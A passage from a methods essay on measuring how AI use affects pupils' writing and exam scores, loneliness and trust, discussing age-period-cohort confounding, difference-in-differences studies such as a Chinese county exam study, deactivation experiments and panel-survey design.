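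Another option is to study people for whom one causal link is plausibly absent. Fosse and Winship's vocabulary study set a minimum age of 30 for this reason, since it made a link between age and years of education less likely. Among office workers aged 35 to 45, age might have little effect on either AI use or writing. If so, researchers could measure the causes of the age effect instead of the period effect, and missing some of them would lead to little error, though the results would not apply to fifteen-year-olds.

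Researchers can also estimate how much AI use contributed to a change in pupils' scores without knowing why AI use changed. In the numerical example, fifteen-year-olds in 2034 score 4 points lower than fifteen-year-olds in 2024 and use AI for 5 more hours a week. Each weekly hour of AI use lowers scores by 0.4 points, so AI use accounts for 2 of the 4 points. Researchers do not have to measure reading, provided that it is unrelated to AI use among pupils of the same age in the same year.

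The 2 points could still be a period effect, a cohort effect or a mixture, because the pupils in 2034 were also born ten years later. If neither the later year nor the later birth date reduces AI use, the period effect through AI is a loss of 0 to 2 points.

Winship and Harding reasoned in the same way about church attendance, which in their model depended on age and period but not cohort. If cohort also affected it, researchers could estimate only the combined effect of all three through church attendance, which was 0.056. The total period effect on alienation would still be between 0.85 and 0.90 if none of the three parts were negative, but it would have no such limits if the parts could have opposite signs.

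This modest version needs a trustworthy estimate of the effect of an hour of AI use, which varies with how people use it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly assigned undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without access to AI. Those with access did better on unaided tests straight afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. The tests measured knowledge of the topic, not writing skill.

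In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Access raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such trials do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. It also notes that an AI tutor designed to guide students largely avoided the drop in exam scores. Researchers should therefore enter tutoring and ghostwriting into the model as separate causes.

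### Limits on what remains unexplained

Researchers who cannot measure every cause can combine the method with bounding analysis. In the numerical example, let u be the part of the period slope that runs through unmeasured causes. With only AI use measured, the true slopes are:

- age: 0.1 − u
- period: −0.2 + u
- cohort: −0.2 − u

Each assumption about u gives a range for all three.

| Assumed yearly effect of unmeasured causes | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
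|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| A loss of 0 to 0.3 points | 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.5 to −0.2 | −0.2 to 0.1 |
| Anything from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 | −0.5 to 0.1 | −0.5 to 0.1 |

In the second row, the period effect lowers scores by at least 0.2 points a year, but later cohorts could write better or worse than earlier ones. Reporting only the first row would present a generational decline as a finding, when it depends on the assumption that no causes are missing.

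The main advantage over ordinary bounding is that researchers do not have to assume whether AI helps or harms writing. They estimate AI's effect and make assumptions only about other causes, such as reading and phone use, for which they have evidence from before chatbots. However, the table is based on the assumption that AI use depends only on the survey year. If it also depends on age and birth year, researchers also need to limit how AI's effect can be divided among age, survey year and birth year.

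Fosse and Winship similarly combined measured education with an assumption about unmeasured media habits to set an upper limit on the cohort slope for vocabulary. They concluded that future models should also measure media use.

Comparing tasks can help researchers judge how much of a change AI use does not explain. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, including eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. To isolate AI's influence on students' mathematics, it compared problems that were more and less susceptible to AI, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Worse sleep or weaker teaching would probably affect supervised work too, so a decline in supervised work could indicate how much of the overall decline AI use does not explain.

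## Using experiments and differences in when people took up AI

Researchers can also remove the general trends by comparing AI users with non-users of the same age on the same date. Worse teaching, less reading and growing up should affect both groups' scores alike. The gap between the groups' scores then reflects the effect of AI use and any other differences between users and non-users.

Random assignment evens out those other differences. When researchers can't assign AI use at random, they often use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change among people who take up AI with the change among people who have not. If adopters' average score falls from 72 to 68 while non-adopters' rises from 70 to 71, the estimated effect is −4 − 1 = −5 points. The adopters' initial two-point lead cancels out. The estimate is correct if, without adopting AI, the adopters would have had the same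 average change as the non-adopters. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*.

Neither experiments nor differences in when people took up AI explain why the effect of AI use differs between ages, years or groups of adopters. Below, α, π and γ are the slopes of that effect for age, period and cohort, and δ, τ and φ are its slopes for adoption date, time since adoption and age at first use.

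### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, applied difference-in-differences to 30 months of exam results, dated between September 2022 and June 2025, for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18) in a county in central China. At the end of that period, the local education bureau asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI, and teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps. The share of pupils who reported using it had risen from almost zero to about 80%.

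For pupils who started using AI in a given month, the researchers measured how much scores had changed since the month before they started. They then subtracted the change among pupils who had still not used AI by June 2025. Percentages in the table are relative to the average score of pupils who had not yet started using AI.

| Outcome | Effect of adopting AI | Time since adoption |
|---|---|---|
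| Homework scores | +18% | 6 to 10 months |
| Time per homework assignment | −19 minutes, from about 64 | 6 to 10 months |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% | 6 to 10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam | −18% | 2 years or more |

Across all adopters, including recent ones, the loss on each entrance exam was about 7%. On the monthly exams, pupils lost most in social sciences (27%) and least in Chinese (9%). Those who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

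Most users seem to have had AI do their homework. After more than five months of use, 81% finished their assignments in under 50 minutes, while non-users generally took longer. These faster users got high homework marks but poor exam results. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had exam scores similar to those of non-users.

The Google researcher Blake Richards used this last result to argue that AI users do as well as others, or better, after controlling for study time. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay on the study, objects that controlling for study time removes the main finding. The objection is sound, because if AI shortens pupils' homework and they learn less as a result, AI has still harmed them. But Strömberg and colleagues did not assign homework time at random, so making AI users spend longer on homework might not restore their scores.

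The county's average exam score fell much less than adopters' scores. The researchers estimate that AI lowered the average by 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, and by 9.9% in June 2025, mainly because many more pupils were using AI by then. The loss per user after five months shrank over the same period.

### Whether the losses are real, and how large

Before they started using AI, future users' average exam score was only about 0.2% higher than that of never-users, and the two groups' scores followed the same trend. Their family backgrounds were also similar.

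Two groups can have identical trends before one adopts AI and still diverge afterwards for reasons other than AI. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) shows that this can happen when outcomes depend on earlier outcomes. Another risk is that the same event leads to both AI use and a worse outcome. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes notes that many Chinese parents leave their children behind to work elsewhere, and that a pupil whose parents leave might both fall behind at school and turn to AI.

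Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who were not using AI saw their scores fall by more than 20% within six months. Demombynes accepts that such shocks probably played a very minor role. They could not easily explain an average loss of 20%, because most adopters would have had to suffer a rare setback around the time they started using AI.

Teachers or classmates could also have distorted the comparison. If teachers set easier exams as more pupils used AI, the monthly exams would understate the loss. But users lost a similar 23% on county-wide exams, where every school used the same questions. The scores of pupils who never used AI did not vary significantly with the share of their classmates who did.

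The size of the effect is harder to accept than its direction. A 20% fall is 1.4 standard deviations, which the World Bank calls extraordinarily large, comparing it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from AI tutoring in Nigeria. The newsletter Forked Lightning calls a gain of about 0.2 from the learning software Mindspark "massive", and notes that this was less than half the gain in an earlier, much smaller trial.

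The loss is so large partly because it is measured in standard deviations of pupils' averages over seven to nine subjects. These averages vary less than scores in one subject, so the same percentage loss is more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations, which is still more than three times the roughly 0.25 that *The 50 Percent Problem* gives for American pupils' losses in mathematics after the pandemic.

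Spending less time on homework does not obviously explain such a large loss either. Users saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, only 5% to 6% of their study time. The researchers suggest that homework is an unusually effective form of practice and that pupils probably used AI for other schoolwork too.

Some of the published figures also need explaining. About three-quarters of the families are reported to have monthly incomes below 1,000 yuan, although the county's economic output is over 3,000 yuan a month per person. When the researchers added pupils who had not yet adopted AI to the comparison group, their estimates and standard errors stayed the same to two decimal places, which would be surprising if the software had used the larger group.

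Experiments on shorter use have found effects in different directions. Contractor and Reyes gave undergraduates access to AI, and those students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on unaided tests. They used it for one topic under supervision, whereas the Chinese pupils used it as they liked for months. Literature reviews do little to settle the question. A journal has retracted a prominent meta-analysis by Wang and Fan that had found large gains from ChatGPT, according to the American education policy centre NEPC. Strömberg and colleagues cite that meta-analysis for comparison.

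The Chinese study is good evidence that unsupervised AI use harmed learning in the county it studied, especially because heavier users had larger losses and the losses began when pupils started using AI. Its estimate of a 20% loss needs to be replicated elsewhere before schools rely on it.

### Younger pupils, later years and longer use

Strömberg and colleagues also found that lower-secondary pupils lost more on monthly exams than upper-secondary pupils (24% compared with 17%). This could be a life-stage effect, since teachers said in interviews that older pupils had more supervised work and less freedom to use AI. It could also be a cohort effect, since the younger pupils were born about three years later and may have been younger when they first met chatbots.

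The data cannot settle this because they include records only from each pupil's current school. The table shows which grades each group of pupils appears in.

| Grade in June 2025 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 11 | | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | | | 10 |
| 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 8 | | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | | | 7 |

No group appears in both lower and upper secondary school, but with another year of records, researchers could follow the grade 9 pupils of 2025 into grade 10. If successive groups each lost less as soon as they entered upper secondary school, that would suggest the school stage explains the smaller losses, because a lasting cohort difference would not change at that point.

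The loss after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. If pupils' ages had stayed the same, this decline would equal π + γ + δ, because the exam date, birth date and adoption date would move forward together. Chatbots or habits may have improved, later-born pupils may cope better, or later adopters may differ from earlier ones.

The researchers tried to rule out a change in who was adopting AI by following only the pupils who had started in October 2022. These pupils' losses shrank in much the same way, so the researchers concluded that the effect of AI itself had changed, perhaps because pupils or teachers had adapted. But these pupils were also getting older and gaining experience with AI, so the decline in their losses is α + π + τ. They were in grades 7 and 10 in early 2023, and in grades 9 and 12 by June 2025. If the seven-point gap between school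 levels is an age effect spread evenly over three grades, moving up two grades would account for nearly 5 of the 9 points by which the loss shrank.

The earliest figures are also doubtful. The first estimate, for February 2023, depends on pupils who said they had started using AI in September 2022. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and Doubao, one of the most popular apps in the county, did not come out until August 2023. It is unclear what those pupils were using, and some may have misremembered when they started.

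Even if the decline is real, it may not continue. *The 50 Percent Problem* notes that companies now market AI agents to students, and that these agents can complete whole tasks for them.

The evidence that losses grow with time since adoption is stronger for monthly exams, where losses built up over about six months and then levelled off. Pupils adopted AI in many different months, so a single event in the county could not easily explain why each pupil's losses began at adoption. Losses also grew by about 20 points in six months, much faster than the 9-point change over more than two calendar years. They may have grown because pupils got better at outsourcing their homework, or because gaps in their knowledge made later lessons harder. Some pupils may also have registered for an app months before using it regularly, which would make the build-up look slower than it was.

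On entrance exams, the loss seemed to keep growing for two years. The researchers plausibly suggest that this is because the exams cover several years of lessons, so recent adopters had learned most of the material without AI. But the estimates come from a single exam season, so pupils with two years of use had all started earlier, and with older chatbots, than those with six months. Among adopters, pupils with the highest initial scores had also started two to three months earlier than those with the lowest, and strong pupils lost more. Comparing the 2025 results with those of later years would show whether pupils who had used AI for the same length of time, but started at different dates, had the same losses.

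### Two weeks without ChatGPT

An experiment provides better evidence of an average effect on social life. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked over thirty assistants and checked for messages sent to ChatGPT from any device.

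Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16. People in the two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Some said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. The experiment had no significant effect on mood or time spent working.

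The effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, but the results were similar after adjusting for dropouts. All participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded people who felt they could not do without it.

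Random assignment supports the average result but does not explain why the effect varied between participants. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become a bigger part of people's routines over time. If so, the effect might also be larger among people who used AI for longer each day, but the researchers found no such link.

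People who opened accounts early may also have differed from later users before they started using ChatGPT. For example, they may have been more likely to work alone at a computer, and so have gained more company during a break from AI. The researchers could randomly assign who went two weeks without ChatGPT, but not the year each person first signed up.

Repeating the experiment in 2028 would help less than one might expect. Suppose that in both experiments the effect on loneliness was −0.2 for people who joined in 2023 and zero for those who joined in 2025.

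| Account opened | Effect in 2026 | Effect in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 |

A negative number means that giving up AI reduces loneliness. The obvious explanation is that early adopters differ from later ones (δ = 0.1) and length of use has no influence. Another possible explanation is that each year of use makes giving up AI more beneficial by 0.1 (τ = −0.1), while changes in AI make it less beneficial by 0.1 every calendar year (π = 0.1). If the second explanation is right, ChatGPT makes someone lonelier after five years of use than after one, but improvements in the product hide this.

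Researchers could recruit people who have never used AI and randomly choose who starts now and who starts in two years. Early and late starters would then be the same kinds of people. The results might not apply to everyone, though, because people who still avoid AI in 2026 may be unusual.

### A chatbot's voice and four generations

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, tested whether a chatbot's presentation changes how people judge it. They showed 1,485 American adults the same 20 questions and answers about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some people, chosen at random, only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The system referred to itself as either "I" or "the system".

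The voice made the system seem slightly more human-like and its answers seem slightly more accurate, and the researchers found no difference in these effects between age groups. Whether the system called itself "I" or "the system" made no difference. These results are about how answers were presented, since every answer was accurate and participants could not ask their own questions.

Members of Gen Z, then aged 18 to 26, rated the system as less trustworthy and less human-like than average. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a generation, so this difference between age groups is an ordinary cross-sectional gap, even though it comes from an experiment.

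Cohn and colleagues tried to distinguish age from generation by comparing how well two kinds of model fitted the ratings. One assumed that ratings changed in a straight line with age, and the other divided people into four generations. The generational model fitted overall trustworthiness slightly better, while the straight-line model fitted a measure of "emotional trust" better. Everyone took part at about the same time, so each generation was also an age band. The generational model's better fit therefore shows only that ratings did not change in a straight line with age, which could be due to either an age effect or a cohort effect. The voice had a similar effect at all ages, but this does not rule out either one, because the two could cancel out.

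The experiment is older than its publication date suggests. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) had already reported results from the full sample of 2,165 people, which included these participants. The age bands match the usual birth years for each generation only if the survey took place around 2023. Many participants had probably used chatbots very little, so repeating the experiment could produce different results even among people of the same ages.

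### When everyone has adopted AI

Difference-in-differences becomes much less informative once everyone uses AI. In an invented example, writing scores would have stayed at 70 without AI, but they fall by one point for each year of use.

| Started using AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 70 | 69 | 68 | 67 | 66 |
| 2026 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 69 | 68 |
| Never | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

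Suppose a researcher estimates the effect on the 2026 adopters by comparing them with the 2024 adopters. Both groups lose a point between 2025 and 2026, so the estimate is zero, but a comparison with never-users would show the correct effect of −1. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* calls comparisons with earlier adopters "forbidden" because they are valid only if the effect on those adopters has stopped changing. Conventional regressions include them automatically. In the Chinese data, the conventional regression gave an average exam loss of 10.4%, compared with 13.5% from the method that avoids such comparisons.

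Without the never-users, the 2026 adopters can still serve as the comparison group until they adopt AI. After that, both groups lose a point a year, so the researcher cannot tell whether AI's harm is still growing or something else has begun to lower everyone's scores.

The problem is worse if future adopters' outcomes might already have been changing differently before they started using AI. If researchers allow for this and have no never-users to compare with, they can add any number to the yearly growth of the effect and still fit the data equally well by adjusting the calendar trend and the groups' starting levels.

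Researchers can usually still estimate changes in the slope, as they can with age, period and cohort effects. For instance, they could detect that losses stopped accelerating after six months. But the data can't identify the slope itself, and software may handle this by dropping an arbitrary group or year and then reporting a meaningless trend.

Studies that begin now face a related difficulty because many participants will already be using AI at the first interview. Sun and Abraham (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, note that researchers cannot separate time since adoption from calendar time in a group that is treated throughout the study. *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings* (2024) shows that by comparing such people with never-users, researchers can estimate how much the effect changed between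 two dates, but not the effect itself. If AI lowered scores by 5 points in 2026 and 6 points in 2028, they would find only the change of −1 point. They would also have no scores from before adoption to check for parallel trends.

### Finding people without AI

People who have never used AI are the simplest comparison group, but they are becoming rarer and less typical. In the Pew survey, most adults under 30 had used a chatbot and most adults 65 and over had not, so a 20-year-old non-user is less typical of their age group than a 70-year-old non-user. If AI appears to affect young people more, part of the difference could be because the young non-users are unusual.

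Researchers can add people who have not yet started using AI to the comparison group. *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (2020) explains that this requires a stronger assumption, because groups that adopted at different dates must also have had parallel trends before adopting. But it lets researchers use more data and get more precise estimates, as *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) points out. The added group might be pupils who start next year, who probably resemble this year's starters more closely than committed refusers do.

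Bans can give researchers a comparison group of people who would otherwise have used AI. If some schools ban chatbots while similar schools do not, researchers can compare the changes in their pupils' unaided work. Researchers also need to measure how many pupils ignore the ban. Some students in China still used GPT through private networks after it was banned there.

*The 50 Percent Problem* also reports that Chinese AI companies disable their products during important exams. Researchers could use these shutdowns to compare how heavy and light users cope with suddenly losing access. But a few days without AI would show little about its long-term effect on learning, and most pupils behave differently in exam weeks.

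A school authority can get better evidence by introducing an AI tool in stages. For instance, it could draw lots to choose which of 80 schools start in 2027, 2028 and 2029, and which wait until 2032. Early adoption would then be random, and for several years researchers could compare pupils of the same age on the same date who had used the tool for different lengths of time. The last group of schools should wait for as long as the authority can justify, because only that group provides evidence about slow, steady effects. The results would show the effect of a school offering the tool, since pupils in the waiting schools could still use chatbots at home.

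Pupils in a school that starts in 2027 will also be different ages when they first use the tool. If all the schools used the same version, researchers could rule out the possibility that later starters do better only because they get a better product.

Researchers can use differences between countries when a rule applies only to certain ages. Suppose one country bars under-16s from chatbots and its neighbour does not. Researchers could compare how the gap between fifteen-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds changes in each country after the ban. This would cancel out any national trend that affects both ages equally and any difference between those ages that both countries share. The comparison would fail if, say, the first country also changed its curriculum for fifteen-year-olds in the same year.

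An effect found in one country may also not hold in another. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found that humanlike design leads people to attribute more human traits to AI, but its effects on trust differ between countries. Cohn's American results therefore can't replace the missing evidence from other countries.

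### The same experiment every four years

The results of the hypothetical 2026 and 2036 experiments could mean either that AI was becoming more harmful or that later-born people were more vulnerable. A series of experiments could help distinguish these explanations if it used the same procedure throughout and varied one thing at a time.

For example, researchers could run an experiment in 2027, 2031 and 2035 with new participants aged 15, 19 and 23 each time. Because the rounds and the ages are both four years apart, every round would include people born in 2012. Recruiting new participants for each round would avoid panel conditioning. In each round, researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four groups for a year and then give everyone the same unaided writing test.

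| Group | Compare it with | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot for writing | | |
| Current chatbot for the whole year | No chatbot | The effect of current AI at that age and date |
| 2027 chatbot for the whole year | Current chatbot for the whole year | The effect of changes in the chatbot since 2027 |
| 2027 chatbot for the last six months | 2027 chatbot for the whole year | Mainly the effect of a longer period of use |

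In 2027, the current chatbot would be the 2027 chatbot, so the first round would need only three groups. People who start six months later are also six months older at the start, but this is likely to matter much less than the difference between starting at 12 and at 16.

Repeating the experiment at the same ages would also reveal sudden differences between cohorts. For example, it could show that the 2027 chatbot lowers most people's scores by 2 points but lowers the scores of people born in 2012 or later by 4.

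| Age | 2027 | 2031 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | **−4** | −4 | −4 |
| 19 | −2 | **−4** | −4 |
| 23 | −2 | −2 | **−4** |

The larger loss appears among 19-year-olds in 2031 and 23-year-olds in 2035, as the people born in 2012 grow older. If it came from being 15, it would stay among 15-year-olds, in the top row. If it came from something that happened between 2027 and 2031, it would appear at all ages in 2031. A single experiment in 2027 would show only that 15-year-olds lost more than the other two groups.

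A loss that grew steadily from cohort to cohort would remain mixed up with age and period. But using an archived chatbot would remove changes in the product, which are a major part of π. The rest of π would come from things like school rules and how people had learned to use AI. If researchers had good reason to think that these changed the effect by no more than, say, 0.1 points a year in either direction, they could limit α and γ to ranges of the same width without having to guess how much chatbots had improved or worsened.

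Researchers will find it harder to recruit a comparison group that goes without a chatbot, and harder to interpret the results. METR has already found some programmers unwilling to work without AI. By 2035, most fifteen-year-olds may have used AI for years, so a study that had them go without it for a year would measure the effect of stopping rather than of never having started. Researchers should record each person's earlier use and, where possible, randomly assign starting dates to children who have not yet begun.

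Researchers could repeat existing experiments sooner. The recordings that Cohn and colleagues used are public, so another team could play the same voice in 2027 to people of the same ages as the original participants, and add a group who hear a current voice. Zhao and colleagues' two weeks without AI would also be easy to repeat, with participants grouped by the year they first used any chatbot.

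Researchers who plan experiments with an archived chatbot need to get a copy before the first round. They can store a model with downloadable weights themselves, along with the software and instructions that turn it into a chatbot. A model that runs only on a company's servers may no longer exist in 2035.

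## Choosing whom to follow and how often

Experiments can measure the effect of two weeks without AI or a year with it, but researchers cannot randomly assign children to grow up with or without chatbots. To see how unaided writing, friendships and trust develop over decades, they also need a large panel. They must choose its members carefully at the start, because they will have no 2027 test results for anyone they add in 2035.

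### Several birth cohorts at once

A study of a single birth cohort takes ten years to cover ten years of life, and it offers no other cohort to compare at the same age. Researchers can avoid both problems by starting several cohorts together. In the design below, they begin with five two-year age groups, test them every two years, and add new nine- and ten-year-olds at every wave (round of testing). Each cell gives the birth years of the people in it.

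| Age | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | **2017–18** | 2019–20 | 2021–22 | 2023–24 |
| 11–12 | 2015–16 | **2017–18** | 2019–20 | 2021–22 |
| 13–14 | 2013–14 | 2015–16 | **2017–18** | 2019–20 |
| 15–16 | 2011–12 | 2013–14 | 2015–16 | **2017–18** |
| 17–18 | 2009–10 | 2011–12 | 2013–14 | 2015–16 |
| 19–20 | | 2009–10 | 2011–12 | 2013–14 |
| 21–22 | | | 2009–10 | 2011–12 |
| 23–24 | | | | 2009–10 |

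By 2033 the study covers ages 9 to 24, although nobody has been in it for more than six years. Researchers should also follow some adults, such as people aged 35 to 44 or 65 to 74 at the start. Including adults helps show whether a sudden change reached everyone or only the young. The PISA data on loneliness could not show this because they covered only fifteen-year-olds.

The design allows five kinds of comparison, where α, π and γ are the age, period and cohort slopes of the outcome.

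| Comparison | Example | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Within a column | Ages 11–12 and 15–16 in 2029 | α − γ |
| Along a row | Ages 13–14 in 2027 and in 2031 | π + γ |
| Along a diagonal | People born in 2013–14, in 2027 and in 2031 | α + π |
| Two diagonals over the same years | Changes from 2029 to 2031 among people born in 2013–14 and in 2015–16 | A bend in the age effect |
| Two diagonals over the same ages | Changes between ages 13–14 and 17–18 among people born in 2013–14 and in 2015–16 | Whether the cohorts' paths differ |

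Suppose people born in 2013–14 gain 16 points in unaided writing between ages 13–14 and 17–18, while those born two years later gain only 12. Straight-line trends cannot explain this difference, because they would give both cohorts the same gain. Either conditions became worse for everyone's writing, or something held back the later cohort in particular. The second explanation is more likely if adults' scores kept to their earlier trend in those years.

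The steady trends remain mixed up, however many cohorts and waves the researchers add.

### Enrolling children before they use AI

In surveys by the American research organisation RAND, the share of middle-school pupils using AI for homework rose from 30% in May 2025 to 46% in December, as Prothero reported in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (2026). A panel that recruits at twelve or thirteen will therefore miss the chance to test many of its members before they start using AI. Recruiting at nine would let researchers test more children before they start, and record when they start as it happens instead of relying on memory.

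Tobacco researchers did something similar in the American PATH study. Its first wave had 45,971 adults and young people, and the study also sampled 7,207 "shadow youth" aged 9 to 11, according to the data archive ICPSR. An AI study would need to test its nine-year-olds immediately, since their early scores are the main reason for enrolling them.

If most children already use chatbots by age nine, this plan will fail and new entrants will have to be younger. The plan also depends on parents giving permission. *Introducing the UAS' new teen panel* (Rapaport, 2026) describes recruitment for the Understanding America Study, a panel of American households. Of 1,708 adults asked for permission to invite a teenager, 52% agreed for at least one. About 60% of the teenagers with permission then gave their own consent. Only one actively refused, and the usual difficulty was getting a reply.

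Even after weighting, only 19% of the teenagers who joined came from households where nobody had studied beyond high school, compared with 31% in the population. Researchers cannot simply use parents' answers in place of the missing teenagers' answers. In the same panel, 27% of teenagers said they used AI for schoolwork at least two or three times a week, but only 9% of parents said their child did.

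### Keeping people who use little AI

The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that the share of American adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November.

With 4,000 people split evenly between users and non-users, researchers can compare the two groups fairly precisely. If only 10% are non-users, the standard error of the comparison is two-thirds larger, and the study would need about 11,000 people to be as precise as with an even split.

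Non-users also differ from users in their views of AI. Only 20% of non-users in the NORC survey had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 80% of daily users. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* reports that 78% of student non-users thought using AI for schoolwork harmed critical thinking, compared with 67% of all students.

The average attitude among non-users can shift because some of them start using AI. Suppose 30 of 100 non-users trust AI, and 20 of those 30 start using it. Trust among the remaining non-users falls from 30% to 12.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers should therefore keep everyone who used little AI at the first wave in one group for analysis, including those who take it up later.

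Researchers should also recruit extra light users, so that they can still compare light and heavy users after most non-users have gone. In November 2025, 26% of adults used AI only occasionally in their personal lives. Zhao and colleagues expect studies of first-time users to become harder as non-users disappear, and recommend experiments in which existing users stop using AI. Researchers could run such experiments within the panel.

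### Covering places with different rules

Only about one in three American middle- and high-school students told RAND that their school had a schoolwide rule on AI and homework. According to K-12 Dive, 9% of middle-school students and 7% of high-school students said their school permitted using AI for homework. Others did not know the rule or said it depended on the teacher. A national sample with one or two students per school would have to rely on answers like these.

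It would be better to recruit whole classes in districts with different rules and ask each school what its rule is and when it began. Districts that expect to change their rules are particularly useful for difference-in-differences if teachers enforce the new rules.

Recruiting by school makes comparisons between schools less precise, because pupils in the same school tend to resemble one another. If a tenth of the variation in writing scores lies between schools and the study takes 25 pupils from each, the variance of such a comparison is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as large as it would be with unrelated pupils. A sample of 4,000 pupils then gives only about as much precision as 1,200 unrelated pupils would. Adding schools improves precision more than adding pupils to the same schools.

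### Spacing the waves

The gap between waves should match the width of the age groups. Suppose researchers use two-year age groups but test every year, and number the years, age groups and cohorts in order. The cohort number then equals the year number minus twice the age-group number, plus an even constant, according to a formula in *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models* (Gascoigne and Smith, 2021). Odd-numbered years therefore include only odd-numbered cohorts.

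If every age in the data is even, people tested in odd years were all born in odd years, so adding a point to the effect of every odd year and subtracting a point from the effect of every odd birth year leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The estimates can therefore show a two-year cycle that does not exist, which a reader might attribute to the release of new chatbots. Testing every two years but analysing single years of age causes the same problem. If the tests take place in odd-numbered years, for example, everyone of an odd age was born in an even year.

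Gascoigne and Smith recommend fitting smooth curves with a penalty for bending, which removed the false cycles in their simulations. But the penalty could also flatten a real jump after an AI release. Researchers who match the age and period intervals from the start do not need the penalty to avoid false cycles.

Two years is too long to wait between measurements of AI use. Among adults aged 30 to 44, NORC found that personal use rose from 61% in April 2025 to 70% in August, then fell to 65% in November. The fall may be due to chance, since each figure probably comes from only a few hundred people. But surveys two years apart could miss even a large rise and fall. A sensible compromise is to test people every two years and send them a short questionnaire about AI use every three months.

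### When taking part changes the results

Contacting participants more often increases the risk of panel conditioning, such as higher scores through practice. Okubo showed that researchers cannot separate a steady conditioning effect from trends across calendar dates and entry dates.

Suppose members gain a point at every wave and new entrants always score the same as earlier entrants did when they joined. Practice could be adding a point per wave. The same scores would also appear if practice had no effect, something else raised everyone's score by a point per wave, and each new intake were a point weaker than the last.

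The usual remedy is a *refreshment sample*, a group of new people drawn from the same population as the existing members. In 2031, for instance, researchers could recruit fifteen-year-olds to compare with members who joined at eleven. If nobody had dropped out, the difference between the groups' average scores would estimate the effect of having taken part. New nine-year-olds cannot be used for this comparison because no existing members share their birth years. The study therefore needs a small refreshment sample at every age as well as a new youngest group.

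Dropout limits what this comparison can establish. Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, calculated the range of possible answers when researchers assume nothing about why people leave. Suppose 80% of members remain and scores follow a bell curve. Those who stayed could be the best 80% of writers, whose average is 0.35 standard deviations above the population average, or the worst 80%, whose average is 0.35 below it. The possible effects of taking part on those who stayed therefore span 0.70 standard deviations. Even with 95% remaining, they would span about 0.22 standard deviations.

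These extremes are unlikely, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about who drops out of the study. Researchers often compare only people who stayed for the same number of waves, which assumes that each intake loses the same kinds of people. An intake recruited in 2031, when AI use may be nearly universal, could lose different kinds of people than one recruited in 2027.

Researchers could also randomly assign half of the 2027 entrants to skip the 2029 writing test while still answering the questionnaires. In 2031 the two halves would have the same ages, birth years and time in the panel, but one half would have taken an extra test. Any average difference between them would be due to that test, provided that skipping it did not affect who dropped out.

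Panel conditioning is less of a problem for comparisons between AI users and non-users. Okubo proves that a regression with a separate effect for each person and for each date removes the linear part of conditioning. The nonlinear part could still distort the comparison, for example if most members began using AI at their third wave, just as their gains from practice levelled off.

### What dropout can do

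*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and invited them back about a year later. Only 439 (37%) returned. Among them, those more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

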